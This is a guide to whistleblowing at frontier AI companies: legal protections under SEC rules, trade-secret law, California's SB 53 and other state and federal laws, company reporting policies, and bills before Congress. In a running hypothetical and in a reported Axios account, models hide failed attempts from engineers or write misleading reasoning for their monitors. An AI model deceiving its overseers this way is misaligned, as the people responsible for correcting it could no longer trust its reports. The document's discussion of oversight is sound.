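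No SEC action against OpenAI over these agreements had become public by early December 2026. The SEC usually keeps its investigations confidential, so outsiders cannot tell whether it examined the complaint and dropped it. Its willingness to bring such cases may also have changed. GAO counted 32 SEC cases about efforts to impede reporting between 2011 and November 2024, including a record 11 in the 2024 fiscal year. The largest penalty was $18 million. The SEC's *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026), which covers its whistleblower programme, lists no cases of this kind. The SEC (2026) counted 348 enforcement actions across all subjects in the 2026 fiscal year, and Law360's *SEC Reports Continued Decline In Enforcement Actions* reported that this was 22% fewer than the year before.

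The rule covers only communications with the SEC about securities law, even when the SEC enforces it vigorously. If a developer tells investors that it tests every model for biological risk and then skips a test, an employee may have a securities violation to report. An employee who finds that a model hides its failed attempts from engineers probably has no such violation to report, unless the company has told investors something false or misleading about it.

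### The trade-secret immunity and its gap

An insider who reports a problem may have to reveal a trade secret, such as how the company trains or tests a model. The Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 protects some of these disclosures, under conditions set out in PolicyRisk's *Title 18, §1833*, an online copy of the statute with a plain-language summary. A person is immune from liability under federal and state trade-secret law if they disclose the secret in confidence to a federal, state or local official, or to a lawyer, "solely for the purpose of reporting or investigating a suspected violation of law". A person who sues an employer for retaliation may also share the secret with their lawyer and use it in the case, if they file any documents containing it under seal.

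If the engineer with the empty test record works at a large developer that SB 53 requires to follow its own safety framework, the engineer can send the release record in confidence to California's Attorney General and rely on the immunity. The immunity requires only a suspected violation, so it applies even if the company turns out to have run the test. It would not cover sending the record to a journalist or, on its plain wording, to the European AI Office, which is not part of any American government.

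The immunity also doesn't cover reports of dangers that are lawful. If no law forbids the company to keep using the model that hides its failures, an employee who gives an official technical details of it is not reporting a suspected violation. Bullock and Arnold describe a harder case, in which a company's tests show that a new model can carry out cyberattacks causing tens of millions of dollars in damage. The company adds safeguards that staff think are easy to defeat, misreports the results in public and releases the model. In 2025, they thought it highly uncertain whether this was illegal. SB 53 has since come into force, but it may not settle the question, because the damage is far below the $1 billion in its definition of a catastrophe. An insider in this position should ask a lawyer whether any law might apply, such as consumer protection or securities law, before revealing technical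 details to an official.

How the insider obtained the material also matters. The Lexaris copy of the statute includes a paragraph stating that the immunity does not excuse other unlawful acts, "such as the unlawful access of material by unauthorized means". An engineer who opens a test record as part of the job is in a much stronger position than one who borrows a colleague's password to open it. The immunity covers liability under trade-secret law, so a lawyer should check separately whether the company could sue for breach of contract.

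Employers must mention the immunity in any contract about confidential information, or refer there to a company policy that explains it. This applies to contracts made or updated after the Act took effect, including those with contractors and consultants. An employer that leaves out this notice cannot recover extra damages or legal fees in a trade-secret case against an employee who wasn't given it, according to PolicyRisk.

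### Equity, share sales and visas

Immunity from a lawsuit does not protect an insider's income. Ganz and Koch cite self-reported data that put the median total pay of engineers at Anthropic at about $557,000 a year, with 44 to 57% of it (about $245,000 to $317,000) in equity. These figures are a rough guide, since people who choose to report their pay may not be typical.

Suppose an engineer on that pay has shares that vest evenly over four years, and loses the job after three. The engineer loses future salary and the final year of equity, which is worth $245,000 to $317,000 if the share price has not changed. If the contract also let the company cancel vested shares, as OpenAI's documents did, the engineer would lose another $735,000 to $952,000, or roughly two to four years' salary. The equity losses would be larger if the share price had risen. There is no evidence in the data that Anthropic's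 contracts contain such a term, but employees at any company should know whether theirs do.

A company can also put pressure on staff by excluding them from share sales, without cancelling any shares. Employees of a listed company can sell their vested shares on the stock market. At a private company they may have to wait years for a tender offer, a sale that the company arranges and whose rules it largely controls. If the company excludes a former employee, it can truthfully say that it has taken nothing away, but the employee can't use the shares to pay rent or a lawyer. An insider therefore has as much reason to check the terms of share sales as the terms on cancellation. Ganz and Koch think that existing case law would probably let a whistleblower who wins a retaliation claim recover lost equity, but the statutes do not say so explicitly and a claim can take years.

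Staff on work visas also risk losing the right to stay in the country, though usually not at once. A worker on an H-1B, a common visa for skilled staff, normally has up to 60 days after losing a job to find a new sponsor, change status or leave, which is very little time to contest a dismissal. A pending application for permanent residence can also depend on the employer. OpenAI sponsors such applications, as the Department of Justice's *Settlement Agreement* with the company implies, though that case concerned discrimination in recruitment, not whistleblowing. An insider whose family depends on a visa should consult both an immigration lawyer and an employment lawyer before making a report that could lead to dismissal.

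### Unenforceable agreements still deter people

A court might refuse to enforce an agreement that forbids reports to the government, but many insiders will never challenge it. GAO interviewed six organisations that advise whistleblowers or employers. Most said that unclear or overly restrictive agreements discourage reports, especially when they do not name the channels that staff may use. Specialists said that a broadly worded agreement would probably fail in court, but that employees may not know this and so may never raise their concern. Two organisations said that the cost of a lawyer can also deter people.

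Six interviews cannot show how many reports are lost, and GAO did not study AI companies in particular. But FTC officials described the same effect. Some people with useful information told the officials that an agreement prevented them from talking, and either declined to cooperate or limited what they said. Others cooperated only after notifying the company under investigation, as their agreement required. The officials said that such a warning gives the company time to prepare its answers and shape testimony.

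The FTC's view that such terms are unenforceable did not help people who believed they had to obey them. For the same reason, Bullock and Arnold argue that OpenAI's promise not to enforce its agreements did not solve the wider problem, because other developers could still propose similar terms and the threat of a lawsuit can silence someone who would have won it. A bill before Congress would declare such waivers void. Until a law clearly does so, an insider who finds a clause that seems to forbid a report to the authorities should ask a lawyer whether it is enforceable before obeying it or giving the company any notice it demands.

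## Raising a concern inside the company

The agreements that AI developers ask staff to sign mostly restrict what they may tell outsiders. They rarely stop an employee from telling a manager that a safety test is missing, and the manager may be able to fix the problem the same day. But the company may also ignore an internal report or punish the person who made it.

### From the first conversation to closure

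The engineer with the empty test record should first ask whoever was responsible for the test. If that person can't produce the result, the engineer needs someone who can order a new test or delay the release. Whom the engineer tells also affects legal protection. SB 53 gives special protection to "covered employees", who are responsible for assessing or managing critical safety risks. Inside the company, it protects them when they report to a person with authority over them, or to another covered employee with authority to investigate or correct the problem.

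After the conversation, the engineer should send the same person a short message with the facts, the question and a deadline for an answer. For example, the engineer could write, "The record had no biological result on 3 March. Has anyone run the test, and can I see the result before Friday?" This raises the concern without accusing anyone and creates a record of what the company knew and when. The message should stay in the company's systems. Under OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026), taking company documents outside its IT system counts as theft "unless protected by law". The engineer can keep a private list of dates and names, but should ask a lawyer before copying anything else.

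An insider who wants to stay anonymous has to decide so before first discussing the concern, because a later hotline report on the same subject will cast suspicion on whoever asked about it. Good hotlines let investigators ask an anonymous reporter questions, which matters because they may drop a vague report. However, an employer can more easily fight a retaliation claim if it never knew who made the report.

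The investigator should have taken no part in the decision and should understand the test or be able to consult someone who does. The company may keep part of the outcome private, for instance if it disciplines a colleague, but it should still answer the original question. It could reply that the test took place on a certain date, that the release will wait for the test, or that a named person decided the framework didn't require it.

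If the reply does not address the concern, the last internal step is to appeal to the board or one of its committees. The *Indicator Whistleblowing Policy Quality Analysis* (2025), by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, rated eight AI companies and gave all of them zero for a formal right of appeal. An insider may therefore have to write to the directors without a procedure to rely on.

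### The OpenAI and Anthropic policies

OpenAI published a three-page policy in October 2024 and replaced it with a 13-page one in January 2026. Anthropic published a narrower policy in December 2025 on breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), its safety framework. AIWI's *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025) summarizes the Anthropic policy's main terms and stresses that the company deals with other misconduct under policies it had not made public.

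| | OpenAI, January 2026 | Anthropic, December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Who may report | Employees, interns, contractors and anyone else providing services | Employees and board members; apparently also research partners and outside evaluators |
| About what | Misconduct, and any good-faith concern that a model or product could cause harm | Suspected breaches of the RSP |
| To whom | Misconduct: manager, HR, Legal, Compliance, security investigators or an anonymous Integrity Line. Safety: normal working discussions, then Compliance or the Integrity Line | The Responsible Scaling Officer, with anonymous reporting through a tool called NAVEX |
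| If an executive is implicated | A check for conflicts of interest before a team takes a misconduct case; possible notice to the board's audit committee | Reports about the Responsible Scaling Officer go to the company's president |
| What the company promises | No retaliation; deadlines for misconduct cases | No retaliation; monitoring, with internal and external reviews |

OpenAI handles misconduct reports and safety concerns very differently. It aims to acknowledge a misconduct report within two business days, and an investigator then gathers documents and interviews the people involved. The person who made the report gets an update within 30 days unless there are extenuating circumstances. After some cases, including those about retaliation, the company may check in with that person 30 to 45 days later.

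A safety concern has none of these deadlines. The Compliance team reviews it with subject experts to check whether the right people are making the decision with enough information. If they are, the team may close the matter. Otherwise, the concern can go to senior leaders, the company's Safety Advisory Group or the board's Safety and Security Committee. OpenAI says this review is not a formal investigation and promises to tell the person who raised the concern when it ends.

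OpenAI's reason is that safety questions need a lot of context and people can disagree about them in good faith. That is true of many safety questions, but a report about a dangerous model can then get a weaker procedure than one about an expense claim. How an insider words a report may decide which procedure applies. OpenAI lists non-compliance with its safety framework, the Preparedness Framework, as a safety concern, but violations of law and intentional violations of its AI policies as misconduct. SB 53 requires large developers to follow their own frameworks, so a skipped test may break the law even if nobody meant to skip it. An engineer at OpenAI should therefore write that the skipped test may violate SB 53 and ask Compliance to handle it as misconduct.

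The employee who has found a model hiding its failed attempts can't use that argument, because no rule forbids what the company is doing. OpenAI's definition of a safety concern is broad enough to cover the report anyway. Staff may also report to an outside authority without telling the company first, which resolves one complaint whistleblowers made in 2024 about OpenAI's agreements. The company still forbids staff to reveal trade secrets except in legally protected disclosures, citing the technology's importance to US national security (OpenAI, 2026).

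AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) called the new policy the most comprehensive at any frontier company. OpenAI had at least partly met 8 of AIWI's 13 recommendations, though it told AIWI that it had begun revising the policy before receiving them. AIWI still found no appeal process and no clear separation between Compliance and the executives. It also warned that a company's promise not to retaliate may give staff no rights they can enforce in court beyond those the law already grants.

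At Anthropic, the main question is who receives the report. The Responsible Scaling Officer in December 2025 was Jared Kaplan, a senior executive. Kaplan would understand a technical report quickly and could probably get something done about it, but may also have helped make the decision being reported. A report about Kaplan would go to the president, another executive. An employee who thinks the leadership as a whole has chosen to ignore the RSP has good reason to write to the board as well.

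Anthropic's *Voluntary Commitments* lists two other channels for safety concerns: an emergency alert system for harmful uses of its services, and a general forum for suggesting improvements. The missing test would belong in the anonymous RSP channel. The model that hides its failures might fit only the forum, unless the RSP covers such behaviour. Anthropic has since revised the RSP, and version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 8 July. Anyone reporting a breach should quote the version in force on the day it happened.

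### Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI and Microsoft

AIWI reported in January 2026 that Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had not published their whistleblowing policies. The Future of Life Institute's ratings below, scored out of ten, are based on what companies had made public and what they told the institute. The ratings date from November 2025, before both of the policies above.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google | Meta | xAI |
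|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting channels and coverage | 7 | 8 | 7 | 7 | 3 |
| Protection from retaliation | 7 | 7 | 6 | 2 | 1 |
| Investigation process | 1 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Governance and quality checks | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Provisions specific to AI safety | 9 | 7 | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Overall average | 4.7 | 4.8 | 4.9 | 2.2 | 1.0 |

Most of these companies make it fairly easy to submit a report, but they commit to very little once they receive it. OpenAI's 2026 deadlines would probably raise its score for investigations, though only for misconduct.

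In a survey by the Future of Life Institute, Google DeepMind said that it acknowledges reports within seven days, gives updates within 30 and reaches an outcome within 90, and that staff may go to a regulator if it misses a deadline. The institute still gave Google zero for acknowledgement and two out of ten for feedback, perhaps because it could not find these promises in any public text. An employee there should check that the internal policy includes them before relying on them. xAI answered that its unpublished policy sets no deadlines and covers only violations of laws and regulations, so an employee worried about a danger that breaks no law would have no clear right to use the channel.

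The institute did not rate Microsoft. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve companies' frameworks, including Microsoft's, against risk management practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Microsoft got 25% for having an executive in charge of risk, because its framework mentions a related role without describing it. Anthropic got 75%, and the median was zero. Microsoft, Meta and Google's parent are listed companies, so they must give staff an anonymous way to report accounting problems to the board's audit committee, but that duty doesn't cover reports about dangerous models.

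Stelling and colleagues also found that most frameworks use phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for major steps, including pausing development. If a framework promises to run a test "as appropriate", a manager can answer a report that the test wasn't run by saying it wasn't appropriate. The insider should then ask who made that judgement, when, and on what evidence.

### What the law requires of internal channels

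SB 53 requires large developers to run a "reasonable internal process" for anonymous reports from covered employees. The employee must believe in good faith that the company has broken the Act, or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk. The company must tell the employee every month how its investigation is going and what it has done in response. At least once a quarter, it must share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors, except those accused of wrongdoing in a report.

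These intervals are too long for an urgent case. If a release is ten days away, the first monthly update may come nearly three weeks after launch, and the directors may not hear of the report for three months. The statute also sets no deadline for finishing an investigation and gives no right of appeal. The engineer would meet the legal standard by using the anonymous channel, but would still need to tell someone who can delay the release.

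The standard for using the channel is also slightly lower than the standard for protection. The company must accept a report made in good faith, but the ban on retaliation covers an employee who has "reasonable cause to believe" what they report. An honest but careless employee could therefore make a report that the company has to accept and still not be protected from retaliation.

Employees outside the covered group have to rely on an older statute. LawAI's *How to design AI whistleblower legislation* calls section 1102.5 of California's Labor Code the most important existing protection for staff at frontier AI companies. It forbids retaliation against workers who report a violation of any law or regulation to the government or within the company. It doesn't cover reports of serious dangers that break no law. A software engineer outside the safety teams could therefore claim protection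 for telling a manager about the missing test, which is a suspected breach of SB 53, but not for reporting the model that hides its failures.

AIWI noticed that OpenAI's policy leaves out several of SB 53's requirements, including the monthly updates, the quarterly reports to directors and a separate route for complaints about senior leaders. OpenAI may follow them in practice, and the law binds it either way, so a covered employee who hears nothing for a month can cite the statute and ask for an update. OpenAI goes further than SB 53 requires in one respect, because it doesn't limit its anonymous channel to covered employees.

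Measure 8.3 of the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of the voluntary code of practice for AI developers, commits signatories to "promote a healthy risk culture". Its examples include anonymous surveys in which staff say they are comfortable raising concerns, internal channels that people actually use, appropriate action on their reports, and a whistleblower policy that the company explains to workers every year. The examples also include not retaliating against anyone who gives the authorities information about systemic risks that they have reasonable grounds to believe is true.

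These are only examples, so a signatory that never surveys its staff has not necessarily broken the code. But they address whether staff trust the hotline enough to use it, which SB 53 leaves out. A company can satisfy California's rules with a hotline that nobody trusts, as long as it answers the few reports it gets. Under the European measure, a lack of reports is a reason to ask whether staff are afraid to make them.

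Separate EU rules protect whistleblowers more generally, and OpenAI's policy reflects them in its European appendix. There, the company promises not to reveal a reporter's identity beyond authorised staff without the reporter's explicit consent, unless the law requires it. Reporters in Europe can also ask to meet with Compliance. For staff elsewhere, OpenAI promises to share names only with people who need to know.

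### Joint objections

Several employees who share a concern can put it in one letter. Managers find it harder to dismiss a letter from twenty researchers as one person's misunderstanding, and harder to punish all twenty. Drafting it together also lets the group catch mistakes. But the signatories may all have relied on the same memo, and some may have signed out of loyalty to colleagues. A useful letter separates what particular signatories saw themselves from what the others infer.

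In 2018 several thousand Google employees signed a letter against Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage, and Google later chose not to renew its contract. Some staff had also resigned and the press had covered the dispute widely, so it's hard to say how much the letter achieved by itself.

US labour law gives such groups limited protection. The National Labor Relations Act protects most private-sector employees, with or without a union, when they act together over their pay or working conditions. It excludes supervisors, managers and independent contractors, and therefore many of the senior people whose signatures would matter most. A letter about a model's danger to the public is mainly about the company's product, so the Act may not cover it. The Act is more likely to cover a group that objects that safety testers are working dangerously long hours, or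 that managers punish staff who report problems. Employees who believe the company retaliated have six months to file a charge with the National Labor Relations Board, one of the outside authorities that OpenAI names in its policy.

SB 53 can protect signatories who are covered employees, but only if the letter goes to the right people. A letter to the head of safety fits the statute much better than the same letter posted in a chat channel that the whole company can read. A small group with a serious concern will often do better to address one named executive, ask for a reply by a set date, and copy nobody else at first.

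### How far staff trust these channels

There is little good evidence on how much employees trust internal reporting systems. AIWI, a whistleblower charity, has interviewed current and former staff at frontier companies and reports that many don't know, understand or trust their employer's system. One felt uncomfortable even asking about the procedure. Another expected that using it would bring subtle penalties rather than dismissal. People who agree to talk to a whistleblower charity may be more worried than their colleagues, so the interviews can't show how common these views are.

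AIWI has designed an anonymous survey with Coventry University for staff at Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft AI, xAI, Anthropic and Meta. It covers the concerns people might raise, what holds them back and which channels they would use. To screen out impostors without collecting names, it includes questions that only people inside these companies should be able to answer. No results had appeared by early December 2026.

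The companies could settle part of the question by publishing how many reports they receive, how many are anonymous and what happens to them. Karl Koch of AIWI has called for this, but Transformer reported in December 2025 that OpenAI had not committed to it. Anthropic's promise to monitor its RSP channel is a step toward this, although AIWI did not know what the company would measure or whether it would publish the results.

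Staff also judge the companies by how they behave towards outsiders. The Information reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and others had lobbied against laws containing whistleblower protections, arguing that the protections could expose trade secrets. When AIWI campaigned for developers to publish their policies, one unnamed company sent it a cease-and-desist letter. An employee who knows their company has done such things may doubt that it will welcome a complaint, even if its hotline works well.

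### The dispute of November 2026

Some concerns are too large for any hotline to handle. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), an Axios report, drew on more than two dozen people familiar with debates inside the two companies. They said many employees no longer believed the most powerful internal models could be released safely. Some of these models hid their reasoning or wrote a misleading version of it for the people monitoring them. Employees feared executives would put profit ahead of safety, and several thought executives had lost touch with how serious the risks were.

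The staff disagreed on a remedy. Some thought researchers could solve the control problem, and others wanted the companies to stop training new models. A third proposal was to keep the best models inside the companies. An Anthropic spokesperson replied that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", and said the company had delayed part of a recent model's training to improve security. OpenAI's spokesperson pointed to new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Neither spokesperson linked these steps to complaints from staff.

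The article relies on anonymous sources, who may not all be employees, and does not show what share of staff hold these views. The split was also not simply between staff and management. Mills notes that Anthropic's head of alignment had written publicly that development was becoming too fast to keep safe, and that OpenAI's chief executive had praised a proposal to limit it.

A formal channel is poorly suited to disputes about whether a decision is safe. If an OpenAI employee reported that the company should stop training, Compliance would ask whether the right people had made the decision and had enough information. The answer could well be yes, and the company could then close the report without anyone having shown that the decision was safe. The employee would do better to ask a narrower question that somebody has to answer, such as which test result would lead the company to stop and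 who has the authority to stop it.

### The dismissal of Ryan Beiermeister

An insider who openly opposes a decision may later lose their job for reasons that outsiders can't verify. Ryan Beiermeister, OpenAI's vice president of product policy, opposed a planned "adult mode" that would let ChatGPT produce sexual content. Altman announced the mode in October 2025, according to TechSpot. OpenAI dismissed Beiermeister in early January 2026, after a leave of absence, as the Wall Street Journal first reported.

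OpenAI and Beiermeister give incompatible accounts of her departure. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Safety VP Reportedly Fired for Sexual Discrimination Against Her Male Colleague* reports that the company told her the reason was sex discrimination against a male colleague. Beiermeister called the allegation "absolutely false". According to Landymore of the news site Futurism, OpenAI said that her departure "was not related to any issue she raised while working at the ...". The timing fits either account, and no public evidence shows which is right.

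SB 53 would probably not have helped, because sexual content in a chatbot is far from the law's definition of a catastrophic risk. In a similar dispute that the law did cover, the employee would have to show only that a protected report probably contributed to the dismissal. The company would then have to prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have dismissed them anyway for legitimate reasons. Dated messages about the concern, and performance reviews from before it was raised, can decide such a case, so a senior employee who plans to oppose a popular product should make sure that both exist.

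### Signs that a channel has failed

Losing an argument doesn't mean that the channel has failed. If someone with authority has looked at the evidence, answered the question and explained the decision, the insider has had a fair hearing, even if the decision still seems wrong. These are better signs of failure:

- Nobody has replied by the company's own deadline, or by the last day on which a reply could still prevent the harm.
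- The report has gone to the person it accuses.
- The reply answers another question, for example that leadership approved the release when the insider asked whether anyone had run the test.
- The investigator closes the case without speaking to the people who hold the records.
- A manager tries to find out who made an anonymous report, or asks staff to stop putting their concerns in writing.
- The company goes ahead with the step in question while the review is still open.
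- The insider loses responsibilities, or gets a sudden bad review, soon after reporting.

One of these alone may be an accident, and a reminder will often fix a missed deadline. If two or three occur together, the insider has good reason to go to the board or an outside authority.

### Why internal reporting still usually comes first

People inside the company can usually check the facts and act on them fastest, and an internal report reveals no secrets to outsiders. If the report doesn't resolve the concern, the written record of it will make a later report to an authority more convincing.

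Most whistleblowers report internally first; AIWI cites a figure of 75% for successful SEC cases in 2021. Most documented retaliation also falls on people who reported internally first, but that is partly because most whistleblowers do. AIWI suggests asking whether senior managers are likely to be unaware of the problem and whether fixing it would serve their interests. If a junior manager skipped a safety test to meet a deadline, executives may be grateful to hear of it. If the executives ordered the shortcut, an internal report mainly gives them a warning.

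The National Whistleblower Center, an American non-profit, advises insiders generally to avoid internal channels, especially those run by a company's lawyers. The law supports this caution for concerns about securities violations. The US Supreme Court has ruled that the Dodd-Frank Act, which protects people who report such violations, does not cover those who report only inside the company. An employee who believes a developer has misled its investors about safety should therefore see a lawyer before first reporting the concern internally, and may want to file with the SEC at the same time as the internal report.

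## Reporting to a government authority

An insider who gets no useful answer inside the company can take the concern to a public authority. How far the law protects them depends on where they work, what job they do and whether the danger also involves breaking a rule. Two researchers at the same developer, one in San Francisco and one in London, could have very different rights if the company dismissed them after they sent the same memo to an official.

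### California

Most companies that build frontier models have their headquarters in California, where two sections of the Labor Code matter most. Section 1102.5 protects every employee who reports a violation of federal, state or local law. Section 1107.1, which SB 53 added, also protects covered employees who report a catastrophic danger, even if nobody has broken the law.

Until 2026, section 1102.5 rarely protected someone who reported that a developer had skipped a safety test, because the company had usually broken only a promise. SB 53 now legally requires large developers to follow their published frameworks, so section 1102.5 covers a report of a skipped test. An engineer who shows the Attorney General an empty test record doesn't also have to show that the model is dangerous.

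LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, an analysis by a legal think tank, lists other breaches by a large developer that any employee may now report. These include making a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk, changing its framework without publishing a justification, releasing a model without the required transparency report, and missing the deadline for reporting a critical safety incident. The employee needs reasonable cause to believe the breach occurred, and can report it to any government or law enforcement agency.

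This reasoning doesn't hold for developers too small to be required to publish a framework. In January 2026, LawAI knew of only two companies, OpenAI and xAI, that had publicly crossed SB 53's computing threshold, and only OpenAI also met the revenue test. Others may have crossed the computing threshold since. Employees who aren't sure whether the Act applies to their company should ask a lawyer before relying on it.

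Section 1107.1 is mainly useful for reporting dangerous activities that no rule forbids. A covered employee may tell the Attorney General or a federal authority that the developer's activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to the public from a catastrophic risk. LawAI points out that SB 53's threshold of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries in a single incident has some odd results. A danger that would kill 49 people does not qualify, and one that would kill hundreds in separate accidents may not either. A huge cyberattack qualifies if the model carries it out without meaningful human oversight, but not if a criminal directs it.

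SB 53 may still cover the model that hides its failed attempts from engineers, because the Act's critical safety incidents include a model deceiving its developer in order to subvert monitoring. The deception must happen outside a test designed to provoke it and show a materially increased catastrophic risk. The developer must then report the incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services. If it misses the deadline, it has broken the law, and any employee who reasonably believes this has happened can report it. An insider with this concern should therefore ask whether the behaviour makes a catastrophe more likely and whether the company has reported it.

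An employee who suffers retaliation can sue, and the employer faces the heavy burden of proof described earlier. Under section 1107.1, as reproduced by FindLaw, a covered employee can also ask a court for a temporary order while the case continues. The judge must consider whether the company's conduct would frighten other covered employees, and an appeal does not suspend the order. For someone whose visa depends on the job, an early order to restore it may help more than compensation years later. The company may still discipline the employee for unrelated conduct.

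The employee may also be helped by SB 497, which became law in October 2023 according to LegiScan's *Protected employee conduct* (2023). It creates a presumption of retaliation when an employer punishes someone within 90 days of a protected report. If the engineer reports the missing test on 3 March and the company dismisses them in April, the company has to rebut the presumption. If it waits until July, the engineer has to produce evidence linking the dismissal to the report. SB 497 predates section 1107.1 and does not mention it, so a covered employee who reports only a danger that breaks no law may not benefit from the presumption.

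The state can fine an employer up to $10,000 for retaliating. LawAI calls this meagre compared with the $1 million maximum for other violations of SB 53, and thinks a lawsuit by the employee is more likely to deter employers. SB 53 doesn't require the Attorney General to keep a whistleblower's name confidential or to accept anonymous reports. Before sending a report, someone who needs their identity kept secret should have a lawyer ask how the office will handle it.

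### The dispute over who counts as a covered employee

LawAI describes a broad and a narrow reading of "covered employee". The definition depends on responsibility for the risk of critical safety incidents, which include unauthorised access to model weights that causes a loss of property, so on the broad reading anyone who works on information security might qualify. On the narrow reading, only the part of the safety team that deals with catastrophic risks would. As far as is publicly known, no court has had to choose between them yet, so an employee cannot safely assume that the broad reading applies.

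Contractors have no protection under either section, although developers often hire them to test models. LawAI's guide to drafting such laws noted before the bill passed that an earlier version of SB 53 would have covered them. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reports that late amendments narrowed who was eligible and weakened safeguards that critics had wanted. Tech Policy Press' *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* adds that the law's many qualifications will make lawsuits long and expensive.

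The drafters' reasons seem to have been largely political. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee said changes to the bill were meant "to address opposition concerns". The opponents included the Chamber of Commerce, the trade group TechNet and OpenAI, according to CalMatters' *Require AI to test for 'catastrophic' risk*. A co-sponsor said the governor's office had helped shape the final text, and San Francisco Public Press' *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* reports that technology companies, advocacy groups and academics also took part. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote the bill, said in September 2025 that he could not recall many of the details.

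The narrow definition is easier to defend than the politics suggest, because the people responsible for these risks are best placed to judge them. Their reports should therefore be better informed, which LawAI counts as an advantage. But the law already requires reasonable cause, and an engineer from another team who misunderstood a test result would often fail that standard. Limiting the group as well mostly excludes people who have good evidence but aren't responsible for these risks.

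Any employee at a large developer can now report a skipped test or a false statement, which was hardly possible before 2026, so "illusion" is too strong a word for the result. Contractors are still left out, as are ordinary employees who find a grave danger that breaks no law.

### New York, Illinois and federal law

New York gives ordinary employees broader protection. Section 740 of its Labor Law protects workers who report a violation of law, or an activity that they reasonably believe poses a "substantial and specific danger" to public health or safety. The law doesn't limit that danger to listed types of catastrophe or require a minimum number of deaths, and LawAI notes that it can cover significant harm to a single person. Section 740 also protects former employees and many independent contractors.

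In New York, a worker must normally make a good-faith effort to tell the employer before going to a public body. They may skip this step in some cases, such as when the danger is imminent and serious or when they reasonably expect a supervisor to destroy evidence. If the employer retaliates, the worker has two years to sue. Courts can order reinstatement, lost pay and a penalty of up to $10,000, plus punitive damages if the retaliation was wilful or malicious.

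Illinois's general whistleblower law has a similar danger standard for all employees in the state, and according to LawAI, a good-faith belief in the danger is enough. An engineer in Chicago who reports a danger that breaks no law could therefore have stronger protection than a colleague in San Francisco who reports the same danger, unless the colleague is a covered employee and the danger is catastrophic.

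Federal law has no general protection for private-sector whistleblowers, only separate statutes for particular industries and subjects, such as railway safety, food safety and securities fraud. Where none of these applies, courts in many states still forbid firings that violate clear public policy, but LawAI warns that employees can rarely predict how a court will rule. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) says it is unclear whether the law would have protected an OpenAI employee who foresaw the July break-in at Hugging Face and warned the government.

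Staff at companies with federal contracts may have an overlooked reporting route. A federal statute protects employees of contractors and subcontractors who report certain kinds of wrongdoing connected with those contracts, or substantial and specific dangers to public health or safety. They can report to a member of Congress, an inspector general or the official who oversees the contract, among others. An AI developer that sells models to the government may fall under this law, although a lawyer should check whether the danger must be linked to the contract. In 2026, the House took up a bill to widen these protections, according to the Congressional Record.

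### Bills before Congress

The AI Whistleblower Protection Act would replace much of this patchwork for people who work on AI. Senator Grassley introduced it in May 2025 with support from both parties. Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, compare its terms with good practice elsewhere. It would protect current and former employees and independent contractors who report a violation of federal law connected with AI, or a substantial and specific danger to public safety, public health or national security. They could report to the Attorney General, a regulator, a law enforcement agency, any member of Congress, or someone inside the company with the power to act.

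A whistleblower who won would get their job back, twice their lost pay with interest, and compensation that includes legal costs. They would usually have six years from the retaliation to bring a claim. Employers could not force the claim into arbitration or rely on a contract in which the employee gave up these rights.

One phrase in the bill could undo part of this. The bill protects reports of a company's "failure to appropriately respond" to a danger, so the employee may have to show both that the danger exists and that the response was inadequate. Gitau and colleagues object that a company could use almost any response, even a cosmetic one, as a defence. In the case of the model that hides its failed attempts, if managers had set up a working group that met once, the company could argue that it had responded and that the employee's report was not protected. Gitau and colleagues want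 the phrase removed and point out that the federal law for government employees has worked without it for decades.

The bill also leaves out violations of state law, so it would not cover a report that a developer had broken SB 53. It contains no fine for retaliation and doesn't mention equity or visas. Sayidali and colleagues add that it would stop a company from enforcing a gag clause against a whistleblower but, unlike the SEC's rule, wouldn't punish the company for writing one. These critics all want the bill to pass, and the gaps they describe are reasons to amend it. Even as written, it would help an employee in a state that protects only reports of illegality.

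In June 2026 Grassley and Senator Chris Coons, a Democrat, proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the defence authorisation bill. Congress passes that bill every year, so the amendment has a better chance than a separate bill. By mid-October the full House had passed its version, but in the Senate only the Armed Services Committee had approved one (Cooper and Burke, 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*). As of early December 2026, there was no known vote on the amendment or on Grassley's original bill. Any bill that does not pass before this Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

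A third proposal has moved away from protecting whistleblowers. In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a 269-page draft of the Great American AI Act. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* notes that the draft included whistleblower provisions from other bills. It would also have overridden state laws on AI model development for three years. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that the sponsors said the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois were being "federalized", with state attorneys general still able to enforce the standards. Safety groups objected that a federal minimum would become a maximum.

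In July the same sponsors introduced the FRONTIER Act, which Rep. Jay Obernolte's office describes as part of that broader framework. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office (2026) lists no section on whistleblowers. The bill would bar states from imposing new duties on AI developers over catastrophic-risk transparency, audits and incident reports, and the summary names SB 53 among the bill's targets.

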